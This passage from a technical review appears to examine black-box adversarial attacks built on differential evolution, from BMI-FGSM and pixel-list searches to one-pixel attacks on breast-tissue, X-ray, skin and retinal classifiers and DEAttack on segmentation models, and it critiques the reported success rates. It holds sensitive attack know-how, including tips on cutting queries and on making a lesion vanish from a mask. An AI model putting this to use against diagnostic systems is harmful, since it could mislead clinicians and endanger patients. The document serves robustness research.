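Lin and colleagues chose 100 images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and skipped those that the model already misclassified. The ImageNet percentages all fit a total of 74 images, which would make 98.6% a single failure. Success there required pushing the correct class out of the model's top five, a stricter test than changing the label. The untargeted results were:

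| Dataset | MI-FGSM: success | MI-FGSM: average L-infinity distance | BMI-FGSM: success | BMI-FGSM: average L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0.195 | 100% | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.020 | 100% | 0.034 |
| ImageNet | 98.6% | 0.003 | 98.6% | 0.025 |

The success rates support the claim that BMI-FGSM is comparable with a white-box attack, but the perturbation distances do not. Despite the "better perturbation distance" claimed in the abstract, MI-FGSM needed a smaller perturbation on all three datasets. The gap was widest on ImageNet, where BMI-FGSM's perturbation was about eight times as large as MI-FGSM's. The linear model predicts such a gap when many of the estimated signs are wrong, though coarse steps may also have contributed. If BMI-FGSM kept its CIFAR-10 step of 0.01, its perturbation could not have been smaller than 0.01.

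In targeted attacks on ImageNet, BMI-FGSM succeeded 93.2% of the time and MI-FGSM 98.6%. The average distance was again much larger for BMI-FGSM, at 0.046 compared with 0.005.

BMI-FGSM was also much slower, taking 7.4 minutes on average for an untargeted ImageNet attack, whereas MI-FGSM took less than six seconds. BMI-FGSM first succeeded after 861 generations on average, or roughly 86,000 queries at 100 candidates per generation. That is still far fewer than the 301,000 needed to estimate every derivative once.

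The main black-box method compared with BMI-FGSM in the experiments was ZOO, which estimates derivatives by slightly changing values, one batch at a time. BMI-FGSM took less than half as long on ImageNet and succeeded in 93.2% of targeted attacks, compared with 21.6% for ZOO. But ZOO was a weak benchmark by 2020. Zarzecki and Arabas cite an earlier method based on natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates the gradient from random perturbations of the whole image and reportedly needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than changing one value at a time. Lin and colleagues discuss the NES method but did not compare BMI-FGSM with it.

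The BMI-FGSM paper also claims that its adversarial examples transfer to other models better than ZOO's. On ImageNet, this is true only for targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks on two other networks, ZOO's examples succeeded 37.0% of the time on each, while BMI-FGSM's succeeded 28.8% of the time on one and 30.1% on the other.

In a final experiment, BMI-FGSM attacked Aliyun, a commercial image recognition service that returned scores for at most five labels. With a limit of 5,000 queries per image, which cost about $1.50 after a free trial, the attack changed the top label on 92% of 25 images. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 was generous, but the result shows that the attack can work on a real service with incomplete scores and far fewer than 86,000 queries.

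Later researchers also searched for a gradient. Li, Wang and colleagues published *An Approximated Gradient Sign Method Using Differential Evolution for Black-Box Adversarial Attack* in 2022. *A Self-Adaptive Approximated-Gradient-Simulation Method for Black-Box Adversarial Sample Generation* (Zhang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) cites both that paper and BMI-FGSM. Its method adjusts $F$ and the crossover rate during the search, and keeps some information about the size of each derivative as well as its sign. It succeeded on 100% of images against three networks, while BMI-FGSM succeeded on 99.40% against one and 100% against the other two.

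PGD's success rate on the first network, LeNet5, was only 92.75%. This reflects its settings or the gradients it used, not a limit on white-box attackers. All three attacks succeeded every time on ResNet18, but adapting the settings did not make the new method's perturbation smaller. Its average L2 distance was 3.34, compared with 2.18 for PGD and 1.32 for BMI-FGSM.

### Growing a list of pixels

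In *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023) of Delft University of Technology point out that BMI-FGSM needs thousands of iterations, and that so many queries make an attacker easier to detect. They also criticise it for having many settings and for changing pixels all over the image.

In their alternative, a candidate is a list of changed pixels that can grow or shrink. The search makes each new candidate by adding pixels, deleting one, or altering colours with the differential evolution formula, each with a one-in-three chance. It can therefore range over the whole image while keeping each candidate short. Unlike standard differential evolution, its selection step pools parents and offspring and keeps the best 20 overall.

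One version, Pixel-SOO, tries only to change the label. The other, Pixel-MOO, also tries to change as few pixels as possible. The researchers ran both and BMI-FGSM ten times on each of 50 ImageNet images, all of which VGG19 had classified correctly with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. Against VGG16, the results were:

| | BMI-FGSM | Pixel-SOO | Pixel-MOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images fooled in at least one run | 11 | 50 | 50 |
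| Average pixels changed | 8,872 | 67 | 54 |
| Average generations | 178 | 32 | 90 |

Pixel-SOO averages 32 generations of 20 candidates each, or about 640 queries. This small number makes the approach attractive when a service limits submissions, although Pixel-SOO changes each altered pixel far more visibly than BMI-FGSM does.

The comparison put BMI-FGSM at a disadvantage. Bartlett and colleagues gave it 20 candidates and 400 generations, or 8,000 evaluations, while its original settings allowed about 200,000. On ImageNet, it had needed about 86,000 evaluations on average to first succeed, so many failures within 8,000 were to be expected. Its code also labelled a picture of a grey fox as a garbage truck before the attack began, possibly because of how it prepared the image, and could not load another image. The runtimes are not comparable because BMI-FGSM ran on an ordinary processor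 and the other attacks ran on graphics cards. The experiment supports the criticism that BMI-FGSM needs many queries, but does not establish which attack would do best with more evaluations.

The same researchers extended the work in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024). They compared five variants on 150 ImageNet images and five networks, with ten runs per combination and at most 600 generations of 20 candidates. GADE, the single-objective variant, changed the label most reliably. The other four also tried to limit the number of changed pixels. One, based on the NSGA-II algorithm, changed the fewest pixels but succeeded less often than GADE. Another, based on MOEA/D, matched GADE's median success rate of 100% but changed the most pixels.

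A clean-up step reduced these differences by gradually moving each altered pixel back towards its original colour, as long as the model still misclassified the image. On a picture of a Welsh springer spaniel, it cut GADE's perturbation from 28 pixels to 3, the NSGA-II variant's from 16 to 2 and the MOEA/D variant's from 6,098 to 3. The last reduction took 7,739 repetitions and more than 80 minutes, so the clean-up can take more work than the search. An attacker who wants both few queries and a barely visible change would do better to start with a short list.

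### One perturbation for many images

All of these attacks need a new search for every image. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools the model on many images, so the attacker can search once and reuse the result without further queries. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2023) searched for such perturbations in *Universal perturbation generation method of neural network based on differential evolution*, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Both datasets contain small images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values each.

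On the validation images, the perturbations changed the predictions for 72.1% to 87.2% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network, and for 84.7% to 85.8% of SVHN images. In tests of the settings, increasing the number of queries from 50,000 to 400,000 raised the fooling rate only from 81.7% to 81.9%. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made for one network changed 41.8% to 70.0% of predictions when applied to another, so an attacker might not need to query the target network.

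### Medical images

All the results in this section come from everyday images, and medical tests of whole-image differential evolution are hard to find. *CoRPA* (2025), a black-box attack on chest X-ray classifiers, instead uses a text-to-image model to produce altered X-rays. It names NES and SimBA as examples of score-based attacks, but not differential evolution. *LatAtk* (2025) describes research on attacks against medical images as limited, and criticizes many studies for applying methods designed for natural images without allowing for differences in size and texture.

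Researchers who use differential evolution on medical images have tended to make the search smaller. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* uses it to choose a single pixel, DGDE reduces the number of pixels to search, and DEAttack, which targets segmentation models, searches preselected regions.

Evolving signs may work on medical classifiers, because FGSM made Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier wrong on most images with a limit of only 0.3/255. If differential evolution found 55% of the signs correctly, then under the linear model it would need about ten times that limit, or 3/255, for a similar effect. That is still only three brightness levels per value, but the estimate is untested, and a deep network may not follow the linear model.

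## How well do these attacks work on medical image classifiers?

Published success rates range from 0% to 95%, sometimes within a single study. The searches were fairly similar, and the results depend more on which error the attacker wanted, how large the image was, what counted as a success and how good the classifier was before the attack.

### Which images count towards the success rate?

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked IBM's open-source breast cancer detector. The detector takes a 64-by-64-pixel colour patch of breast tissue and returns a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of mitosis, or cell division. Pathologists use the number of dividing cells to judge how fast a tumour is growing. The researchers sent patches to the detector through a web interface and saw only the score. They attacked only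 clear cases, with a score of at least 0.9 for patches labelled as mitosis and at most 0.1 for patches labelled as normal.

Each search used 200 candidates, an $F$ of 0.5 and a crossover rate of 0.7, and ran for at most 100 generations. It built every challenger from the best candidate so far. Searches that tried to hide a mitosis ended after 44 generations on average, or about 9,000 queries. The attack succeeded if it pushed the score across 0.5.

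The software also stopped a search when the candidates' scores were almost identical, with a standard deviation below 1% of their mean. For many patches this happened before the first generation, because 200 random pixel changes had barely moved the score. Korpihalkola and colleagues describe these searches as failures but leave them out of their percentages, which makes a large difference:

| | Hiding a mitosis | Creating a false mitosis |
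|---|---|---|
| Patches attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that continued | 3,749 | 205 |
| Reported successes | 3,407 | 173 |
| Share of searches that continued | 91% | 84% |
| Share of all patches | 64% | 0.2% |

Changing one pixel hid a mitosis from the classifier in 64% of clear cases, which is still a strong result. Creating a false mitosis almost never worked, although the 84% figure makes it look more successful. Stopping early probably did not make the search miss many successes, since lowering the tolerance did not produce more.

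Even the count of 173 successes is doubtful, because the paper reports a median score of 0.31 after the 205 attacks that continued. If 173 of them had passed 0.5, the median would be above 0.5. The researchers may have counted the attacks that stayed below 0.5 instead, in which case only 32 succeeded.

Morshed and colleagues cite the 91% figure without the number of patches it is based on, and instead list it beside the full count of 5,343 mitosis patches. They also use the study as evidence about greyscale images, although its patches are in colour. The original paper's abstract describes a one-pixel change to a whole slide that reverses the diagnosis, but the researchers cut the slides into patches and measured the score of one patch at a time. They did not test whether altering a single patch changes the result for a slide.

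### Can the pixel be made less visible?

The most common attack pixel in the first study was pure yellow, which stands out against pink and purple tissue. In 2021, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, tried to blend the pixel into its surroundings. To hide a mitosis, they minimised

$$\text{fitness} = 0.6\,P + 0.4\,C$$

where $P$ is the detector's score for mitosis and $C$ is the difference in colour between the altered pixel and the average of its eight neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used 1,500 candidates and at most 20 generations. The starting colours were within 50 brightness levels of the neighbours' average in each channel.

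The pixels became less conspicuous, but the attack became much weaker. Across 1,771 mitosis patches, the median score fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. The paper's percentiles imply that between 10% and 20% of the attacks brought the score below 0.5, compared with 64% of all patches in the first study. None of the 2,849 attempts to create a false mitosis succeeded, and the highest score was 0.43.

The researchers attribute the drop to the conflict between fooling the detector and matching the colour, but the colour penalty is too small to explain the whole drop. A perfectly matched pixel that leaves $P$ at 0.94 has a fitness of 0.56, while a pixel that lowers $P$ to 0.10 has a fitness of at most 0.46, even with the worst possible colour. The search would therefore have chosen a bright yellow pixel that worked, if it had found one. The narrow range of starting colours and the limit of 20 generations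 probably kept it from finding many such pixels.

In the new study, the pixels that hid a mitosis best were brown, with almost no blue. In the first study's example, a yellow pixel inside a dark area hid a mitosis. The attacks in the opposite direction mostly placed a black pixel next to other dark pixels. Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that sharp contrast fools the detector, and that it has learned to recognise mitosis by large dark blobs. That would explain why the two directions differ so much, since one bright pixel can break up a blob but one dark pixel cannot create one, though they did not test this.

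### Is it easier to hide a disease or to create a false one?

On X-rays and retinal scans, the difference is reversed. Tsai, Lin and Lee tested five kinds of medical image in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023). They resized the images to 224 by 224 pixels and trained a separate ResNet50 on each dataset. Their differential evolution search used 100 candidates, an $F$ of 0.5, no crossover and at most 100 generations, for a maximum of about 10,100 queries. It stopped when more than 1% of the candidates in a generation succeeded.

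For the four datasets in which every image has one label, changing a single pixel gave these success rates:

| Images | Normal classified as diseased | Diseased classified as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | 64% | 0% |
| Retinal scans | 62% | 0% to 3%, depending on the disease |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 21% | 1.5% for COVID-19, 4% for other pneumonia |
| Skin lesions | 28% | 15% |

The rates for skin lesions come from the study's counts, with benign lesions treated as normal. Those attacks counted as successful if the model predicted any wrong class, so a search aimed at a benign class might have made the model miss more diseases.

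The pneumonia classifier was biased before the attack. It recognised every X-ray with pneumonia but misclassified 35% of the normal ones as pneumonia, possibly because about 73% of the images in that dataset show pneumonia. Many of the normal X-rays it classified correctly were probably close to the decision boundary, so a small change to the image was enough to flip the classification.

But bias of this kind cannot explain the results on retinal scans. The classifier recognised 100% of normal scans, and normal was the largest class, yet altering one pixel still changed the label of 62% of them. High accuracy on a class therefore does not guarantee that its images are hard to attack. The search was also not equally difficult in both directions, because a normal scan could turn into any of three diseases, while a diseased scan had to become normal.

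Allowing three pixels instead of one helped surprisingly little. The success rate rose from 64% to 70% on normal X-rays in the pneumonia dataset, and from 62% to 69% on normal retinal scans. No X-ray with pneumonia was reclassified as normal. Against DenseNet121, another convolutional network, the success rate on normal X-rays in the COVID-19 dataset fell from 18% with one pixel to 16% with three. A three-pixel attack can always copy a successful one-pixel attack by leaving the other two pixels at their original values. The lower rate must mean that the search missed some successful attacks, although a difference of two images in 100 could easily be chance.

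### How much does a weak classifier help?

The skin images allow a closer look, because the classifier was much better at some classes than at others. Recall is the share of images in a class that the model recognises:

| Skin lesion | Images in dataset | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevi (moles) | 6,705 | 95% | 4% |
| Vascular lesions | 142 | 75% | 10% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 74% | 32% |
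| Actinic keratoses | 327 | 62% | 41% |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 61% | 41% |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 56% | 16% |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 35% | 80% |

Except for melanoma, the attack worked better on classes the model recognised less often. The most serious errors were on melanomas, where 15 of 100 attacks made the model classify the image as a mole or a benign keratosis.

The 80% figure for dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, is weak evidence. Tsai, Lin and Lee ran 100 attacks on each class, but they kept a fifth of the images for testing, which leaves about 23 dermatofibromas. The model would have recognised about eight of those, so the researchers must have attacked the same few images repeatedly.

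Which direction looks easier also depends on this small class. The researchers conclude that it is easier to turn a normal skin image into a diseased one, because they counted 83 changes in that direction and 61 in the other. Dermatofibroma accounts for 60 of the 83. Without it, the conclusion reverses, because 23 of 200 attacks on benign lesions (11.5%) produced a disease label, while 61 of 400 attacks on diseased images (about 15%) produced a benign one.

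The abstract says that medical images were vulnerable to the attacks. The results for some classes support this, but single-pixel attacks failed on at least 96% of the diseased X-rays and retinal scans in the table of directions.

### Images with several labels

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once. For the fifth dataset, the classifier gave each of 14 diseases its own confidence and reported every disease above 50%. An image with none above 50% counted as normal. The original one-pixel attack lowers the probability of a single class, so Tsai, Lin and Lee needed a fitness that covers all the labels together. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

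$$\text{similarity} = \frac{l\cdot c}{\max(\lVert l\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert,\;10^{-5})}$$

Here $l$ is the list of true labels and $c$ is the list of confidences. An untargeted attack minimizes the similarity, while a targeted attack replaces $l$ with the labels the attacker wants and maximizes it. The tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero.

A normal image has a label of 0 for every disease, so the similarity would be zero whatever the model's output, and the search could not distinguish good candidates from bad ones. The researchers therefore rescaled the values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, so an absent disease counts as −1 and a confidence of 50% counts as 0.

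An invented X-ray with three possible findings shows how this works. The patient has a nodule, a small rounded spot in the lung, and no other finding:

| Confidence for effusion, infiltration and nodule | Reported findings | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 | Nodule | 0.99 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 | None | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 | Infiltration and nodule | 0.68 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.60 | Nodule | 1.00 |

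The first row is the original image. The search ranks the third row above the second, although a report that misses the nodule is more dangerous than one that adds a false finding. In the last row, all three confidences have moved close to the 50% threshold, so a further small change could flip any of them. The search still ranks this candidate slightly below the original image, because cosine similarity does not depend on how large the numbers are.

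The attack changed the labels of 95% of normal chest X-rays and 85% to 94% of diseased ones. These are the highest rates in the study, but they rest on a generous definition of success. Any change to the set of labels counted, including an extra disease beside the correct one. The 357 successful attacks on diseased X-rays break down as follows:

| Result | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| No disease reported | 156 |
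| Original disease still reported, with at least one other | 120 |
| Original disease replaced by others | 81 |

If the goal is to make a diseased X-ray look normal, the success rate is 156 out of 400, or 39%. That is still much higher than the rate for the other X-ray datasets. A targeted attack might succeed more often, since these searches stopped at any change of label.

The attacks made the classifier label 95 of 100 normal chest X-rays as diseased (95%) and 156 of 400 diseased ones as normal (39%), so the normal X-rays were much easier to change. The researchers conclude the opposite because they compare the number of changes rather than the rates.

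The classifier's training probably made normal X-rays even easier to attack. The researchers removed all normal images from the training set because a model could otherwise reach 94% accuracy by never reporting any disease. A model trained only on images with at least one disease may tend to report disease in a normal X-ray. Of the 95 successful attacks on normal images, 51 made the classifier report infiltration, the most common disease in the dataset.

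### Does a larger image protect the model?

One pixel is a much smaller part of a large image. It is one of 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, one of 4,096 in the patches sent to IBM's detector and one of 50,176 in a 224 by 224 image. Su and colleagues had less success on ImageNet than on the small CIFAR-10 images, but those datasets differ in much more than image size.

In *Medical images under tampering* (2024), Tsai and Lin compared attacks on colon tissue slides and skin lesion photographs at two sizes, 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 pixels. They again used a ResNet50 classifier, with the same search settings as in the 2023 study. This time they explicitly kept only images the model had classified correctly, and ran 100 untargeted attacks on each class.

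On the colon slides, the success rate dropped sharply at the larger size. So few attacks worked that Tsai and Lin did not analyse which incorrect classes they produced. Results on the skin lesions were less consistent. The attack on dermatofibroma worked better on the large images than on the small ones, mostly by causing them to be classified as basal cell carcinoma. Tsai and Lin conclude that image size and success rate have no fixed relationship, although the dermatofibroma result again comes from a class with very few images.

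The comparison does not show why the attack was less successful on larger images. The large images have 49 times as many pixel positions, but the query limit was the same, so the search may have missed more of the damaging pixels. The models for the two sizes were also trained separately and may have differed in accuracy. A test with a larger query limit would help show whether the large-image model was more robust or the search was incomplete.

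Resizing could protect a hospital system in another way. The 2023 study shrank its chest X-rays from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 before attacking them, so each pixel in the small version covers about 21 in the original. If the software averages those pixels, an attacker who can alter only the original would have to change all of them to get the same effect. An attacker who can alter the resized image would not have this problem.

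Colour may also matter, since a colour pixel gives the attacker three values to adjust instead of one. Tsai, Lin and Lee report an average success rate of 25% on colour images and 19% on greyscale ones. But all their colour images showed skin lesions, while the greyscale ones were X-rays and retinal scans, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of colour. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the detailed results, in which the seven skin classes average 32%.

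### Starting with noise and removing pixels

Wang, Wildgruber and Wang (*Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, 2024) expected that changing one pixel would not be enough to attack a medical image of 224 by 224 pixels. Their method, decrease group differential evolution (DGDE), starts by changing the whole image and then removes as many changes as it can, so the number of pixels isn't chosen in advance.

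The attacker first adds random noise to a diseased image, retrying until the classifier calls the image negative. The search then keeps a random subset of the changed pixels and restores the others. For example, it might keep five of eight changed pixels. If the classifier still misses the disease, the search continues from those five; otherwise, it tries a different subset. The method combines this random removal with the usual mutation, crossover and selection steps of differential evolution.

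Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on three datasets:

| | Chest X-rays with emphysema | Skin lesions | Retinal photographs with diabetic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images attacked with noise | 374 | 103 | 1,156 |
| Changed to negative by noise alone | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Average pixels changed at the end | 30 | 18 | 11 |
| Range | 11 to 55 | 7 to 35 | 7 to 21 |

An average of 30 pixels is only 0.06% of the image, but the averages cover only successful attacks. For 36% of the skin lesions, the noise never produced a wrong label, so the search had nothing to reduce. The method limits how many pixels change, but not how much each one changes. The number of changed pixels fell fastest during the first 400 iterations. As it fell, the classifier's confidence in the disease tended to rise back towards 50%, so the smallest perturbations were the most fragile.

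Random noise made the classifier miss the disease in every emphysema X-ray and every retinal photograph, before the search had optimised anything. This suggests that the classifier labels unfamiliar images as negative. The noise was much less successful on negative images, which fits this explanation. If it simply made the classifier unreliable, it should have produced errors in both directions. The result does not show that the model is sensitive to small changes, because noise over a whole image can hide the signs of disease from a human as well.

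This tendency makes the classifier easier for DGDE to fool, and another classifier might not have it. It would also help to know how often 30 random pixel changes fool the same model without any search. If they often do, the low pixel counts reflect the classifier's weakness more than the quality of the method. In Korpihalkola and colleagues' first study, by contrast, 200 random one-pixel changes barely affected 99.7% of the normal tissue patches.

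Wang and colleagues claim that DGDE changes fewer pixels than traditional differential evolution, but they did not run the two methods on the same images. They also don't report the population size, $F$ or the crossover rate, so the number of queries is unknown. The claim that random removal avoids local optima is doubtful too, because each new set of pixels comes from the previous one and the search cannot bring back a pixel it has discarded. If it drops a pixel early that could have fooled the model alone, it may end up needing ten others.

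### Would these errors matter in a clinic?

Tsai, Lin and Lee asked a chest specialist about their results, and he was sceptical that one altered image would do much harm. Doctors look at several images taken from different angles and use the patient's medical history. If they suspect a disease but cannot confirm it, they can arrange a follow-up. An attacker would have to alter several images consistently to defeat these checks.

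The doctor also considered an error dangerous only if the model labeled a diseased image as normal. Diagnosing a healthy patient with a disease, or a sick patient with the wrong one, would probably lead to more tests and a correction. By this standard, the one-pixel attack was nearly harmless on the COVID-19 and pneumonia X-rays, with success rates of 0% to 4%. It remained a concern on the chest X-rays with several labels, at 39%, and on IBM's detector, at 64%.

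His argument depends on a doctor looking at every case. Korpihalkola and colleagues point out that a hospital might use such a classifier to screen images first, so a person might check them only quickly. An attacker may also want false positives. In the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe, the dishonest dermatologist needs the model to find a disease the patient does not have.

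The doctor also thought that one X-ray labelled as infiltration was normal, and that someone had mistaken ordinary muscle for a sign of disease. If a label like this is wrong, an attack that changes the prediction to normal counts as a success even though the new prediction is correct. The study does not estimate how many labels are wrong, so the effect on its success rates is unknown.

Tsai, Lin and Lee suggest that a faulty scanner or a processing error could produce an adversarial image by accident. This is possible, but the attack's success rate is a poor estimate of how likely it is. The search tries up to 10,100 changes and keeps the most damaging, while a fault changes a pixel regardless of the effect on the classifier. In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su moved successful one-pixel changes to random positions, and fewer than 5% still worked.

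### Newer medical models

Nearly all of these results come from ResNet50 or similar convolutional networks, and later work has not broadened the range much. In *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025) again used one-pixel attacks on skin, tissue, retinal and chest images, to test a method that removes noise. Morshed and colleagues list a recent "one-pixel blackout" attack separately from the differential evolution results. It reduced the accuracy of medical ResNet-50 classifiers from 88% to 69%. They also describe OPA4HR, an attack for high-resolution images that estimates derivatives from the model's outputs and reportedly needs about half as many queries.

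Medical vision-language models, which answer in text, often use a different kind of image encoder. Standardised tests are lacking for vision transformers, including the encoder in CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text. Morshed and colleagues warn against taking this gap as evidence that the newer models are either safer or more vulnerable. The transfer attacks in *When Background Matters* do not show how well a search over such a model's outputs would work.

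The results for convolutional networks are hard to extend to transformers and to models that answer only in text. A transformer can combine information from distant parts of the image in a single layer, so the effect of a changed pixel does not have to spread gradually. A model that answers only in text returns no probability for each disease, so differential evolution would score many candidate changes equally.

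## How does the attack work on medical segmentation models?

A segmentation model labels each pixel separately, so differential evolution needs a fitness function that combines thousands of labels into one number. The attack will often have to change more pixels than an attack on a classifier, because one altered pixel may affect only part of the mask. Few researchers have tried it. In 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* noted that little work had been done on one-pixel attacks on medical segmentation. The main differential evolution attack on such models, DEAttack, dates from 2021.

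### Measuring the damage to a mask

Two standard measures compare the predicted mask with the true one, which an expert has usually drawn. If $A$ is the set of pixels in the true mask and $B$ the set in the predicted mask, the Dice score and the intersection over union (IoU) are

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Suppose a lesion covers 1,000 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, and an attack shrinks the model's prediction from 950 pixels to 600:

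| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the true mask | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pixels in the predicted mask | 950 | 600 |
| Pixels in both | 900 | 560 |
| Dice | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| IoU | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Share of all pixels labelled correctly | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The last row barely changes because most of the image is background that the model still labels correctly. The Dice score and IoU leave out this background, so they show the damage more clearly. For a single image, IoU equals Dice / (2 − Dice), so a search would rank its candidates in the same order with either measure. But comparing a Dice score from one paper with an IoU from another requires converting one of them first.

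An untargeted search could use the Dice score as its fitness and keep whichever candidate lowers it more. But the score does not distinguish between missed lesion and falsely marked tissue. For a 1,000-pixel lesion, a prediction that misses 462 lesion pixels and marks no healthy tissue has a Dice score of 0.70, and so does one that covers the whole lesion and 857 pixels of healthy tissue. An attacker who wants the lesion to vanish would therefore do better to minimise the predicted area. On an image with no lesion, the Dice score is zero whether the model marks one pixel or thousands, so it cannot guide a search for a large false lesion.

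The attacker also needs a mask to compare the model's prediction with. Researchers often use the true mask, which a real attacker may not have. The attacker could instead use the model's own prediction for the unaltered image.

Even a model that returns only a finished mask, with no probabilities, gives the search useful feedback. A classifier that returns only a label gives most candidates the same score, but a mask contains a label for every pixel. If one of the 900 correctly marked pixels in the example drops out of the mask, the Dice score falls from 0.9231 to 0.9225, so the search can rank that candidate higher. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that a random search using this kind of feedback reduced a street-scene model's IoU, averaged over the classes, from 77.83% to 2.14% within 50 queries.

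An attacker who sees only the finished mask will miss some progress. A candidate might bring hundreds of pixels close to the threshold without flipping any, and its Dice score would be the same as the original image's. An attacker who can see the probabilities can use them in the Dice formula instead of zeros and ones, so the score changes gradually.

### How far does a changed pixel reach?

A changed pixel can affect only the outputs whose receptive fields contain it. For example, a segmentation model with just three convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters would classify each of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, and altering one pixel could change at most 49 of those classifications.

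In most medical segmentation models, changing one pixel of the image can affect many pixels of the mask. *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Wang and Xu, 2024) describes U-Net, one of the most widely used designs. One half of the network repeatedly shrinks the image, and the other half enlarges it again, using details copied from the first half. Halving the width and height of a 256 by 256 image four times leaves a 16 by 16 grid, so a change at one grid position can spread to at least 256 pixels of the mask. However, each shrinking step keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the effect of the altered pixel may be lost along the way. In a transformer, one pixel could in principle affect the entire mask.

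A changed pixel can affect one of the model's outputs without flipping it. The model may give a pixel in the middle of a lesion a probability of 0.99, and the attack has to push that below 0.5 and do the same for hundreds of neighbouring pixels. This probably explains part of why DEAttack changed more pixels than DGDE, the pixel-removing attack by Wang and colleagues. DGDE changed an average of 11 to 30 pixels to fool classifiers with 224 by 224 images. DEAttack changed about 1% of the pixels, which would be about 500 in an image of that size. The studies used different images and models, so the exact ratio means little.

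### DEAttack

In *DEAttack*, Cui, Chang and colleagues (2021) used differential evolution to attack medical segmentation models without knowing the models' structure or weights. Their abstract mentions tests on public datasets and a set of clinical images. In their medical survey, Dong and colleagues say that the images were CT scans, skin photographs and ultrasound, and that the attack changed 1% of pixels.

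Listing that many pixels one by one would make the search use a very large number of queries. A candidate with 502 grey pixels would contain 1,506 numbers, for which Storn and Price's rule of thumb gives a population of about 7,500 to 15,000, and each generation would use that many queries.

DEAttack therefore narrows the search beforehand by selecting sensitive regions and colours from the original image. According to Dong and colleagues, this is much more efficient than applying differential evolution directly. In a hypothetical greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, limiting the search to 2,000 positions near the lesion and eight grey values would leave 16,000 combinations for each altered pixel, instead of almost 13 million.

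Neither the abstract nor the survey explains how DEAttack finds the sensitive regions or what fitness function it uses. An attacker without the gradient could start from the edge of the predicted mask, where the model is often least certain and a small change is more likely to flip a pixel's label. Taking colours from the image may also make the altered pixels less conspicuous. But the search cannot find a damaging pixel outside its starting regions or colours, so a failed attack is even weaker evidence that the model is robust.

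### Did DEAttack beat gradient-based attacks?

Dong and colleagues claim "better results than gradient-based methods" in their abstract, which does not name the methods, give their budgets or report any scores. They compare DEAttack's efficiency only with that of ordinary differential evolution. The claim is therefore weak evidence that differential evolution is the better search method, especially since the two kinds of attack are hard to compare fairly.

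DEAttack changes only a few pixels but may change each by a large amount, so its perturbation budget is hard to compare with the usual L-infinity limit for FGSM and PGD. Altering 1% of the pixels by 100 brightness levels gives the same L2 distance as altering every pixel by 10 levels. If the gradient-based attacks were limited to 2 levels per pixel, their perturbations would be at most a fifth as large by this measure. DEAttack could then cause more damage simply because its perturbations were larger.

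A gradient-based attack can also limit how many pixels it changes. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (Jankowski, Sobieski et al., 2024) proposes the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA), which at each step changes only the $k$ pixels with the largest absolute derivatives. Suppose five pixels have derivatives of 0.2, −0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and −0.3. With $k$ = 2, FIGA changes the pixels with −0.9 and 0.6, while FGSM would change all five. FIGA then recomputes the gradient and selects again, so it may change more than $k$ pixels in total unless the attacker fixes the selection at the start.

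An attack like FIGA would be a suitable comparison for DEAttack if it were given a fixed set of 1% of the pixels and the same freedom to change them. FIGA came three years later, but JSMA, a similar gradient-based attack that changes one pixel at a time, already existed. Dong and colleagues list JSMA among the attacks that researchers tested on medical images in 2018.

Cui and colleagues attribute their results to the diversity of the population, an advantage that Su and colleagues had also claimed for differential evolution. To test this explanation, both kinds of attack would have to search the same set of allowed perturbations.

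*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment by Paul and colleagues on lung scan classification, in which FGSM, a gradient-based attack, reduced accuracy by 36% and a one-pixel attack reduced it by only 2–3%. Here too the attacks had different budgets, since FGSM could change every pixel.

### The choice of loss

A gradient-based attacker also has to combine the decisions for all the pixels, and does so through the loss. Wang and Xu tested how much the choice of loss matters by running FGSM with three losses against four models that mark the stomach and bowel in MRI slices. They used an L-infinity limit of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.3 brightness levels.

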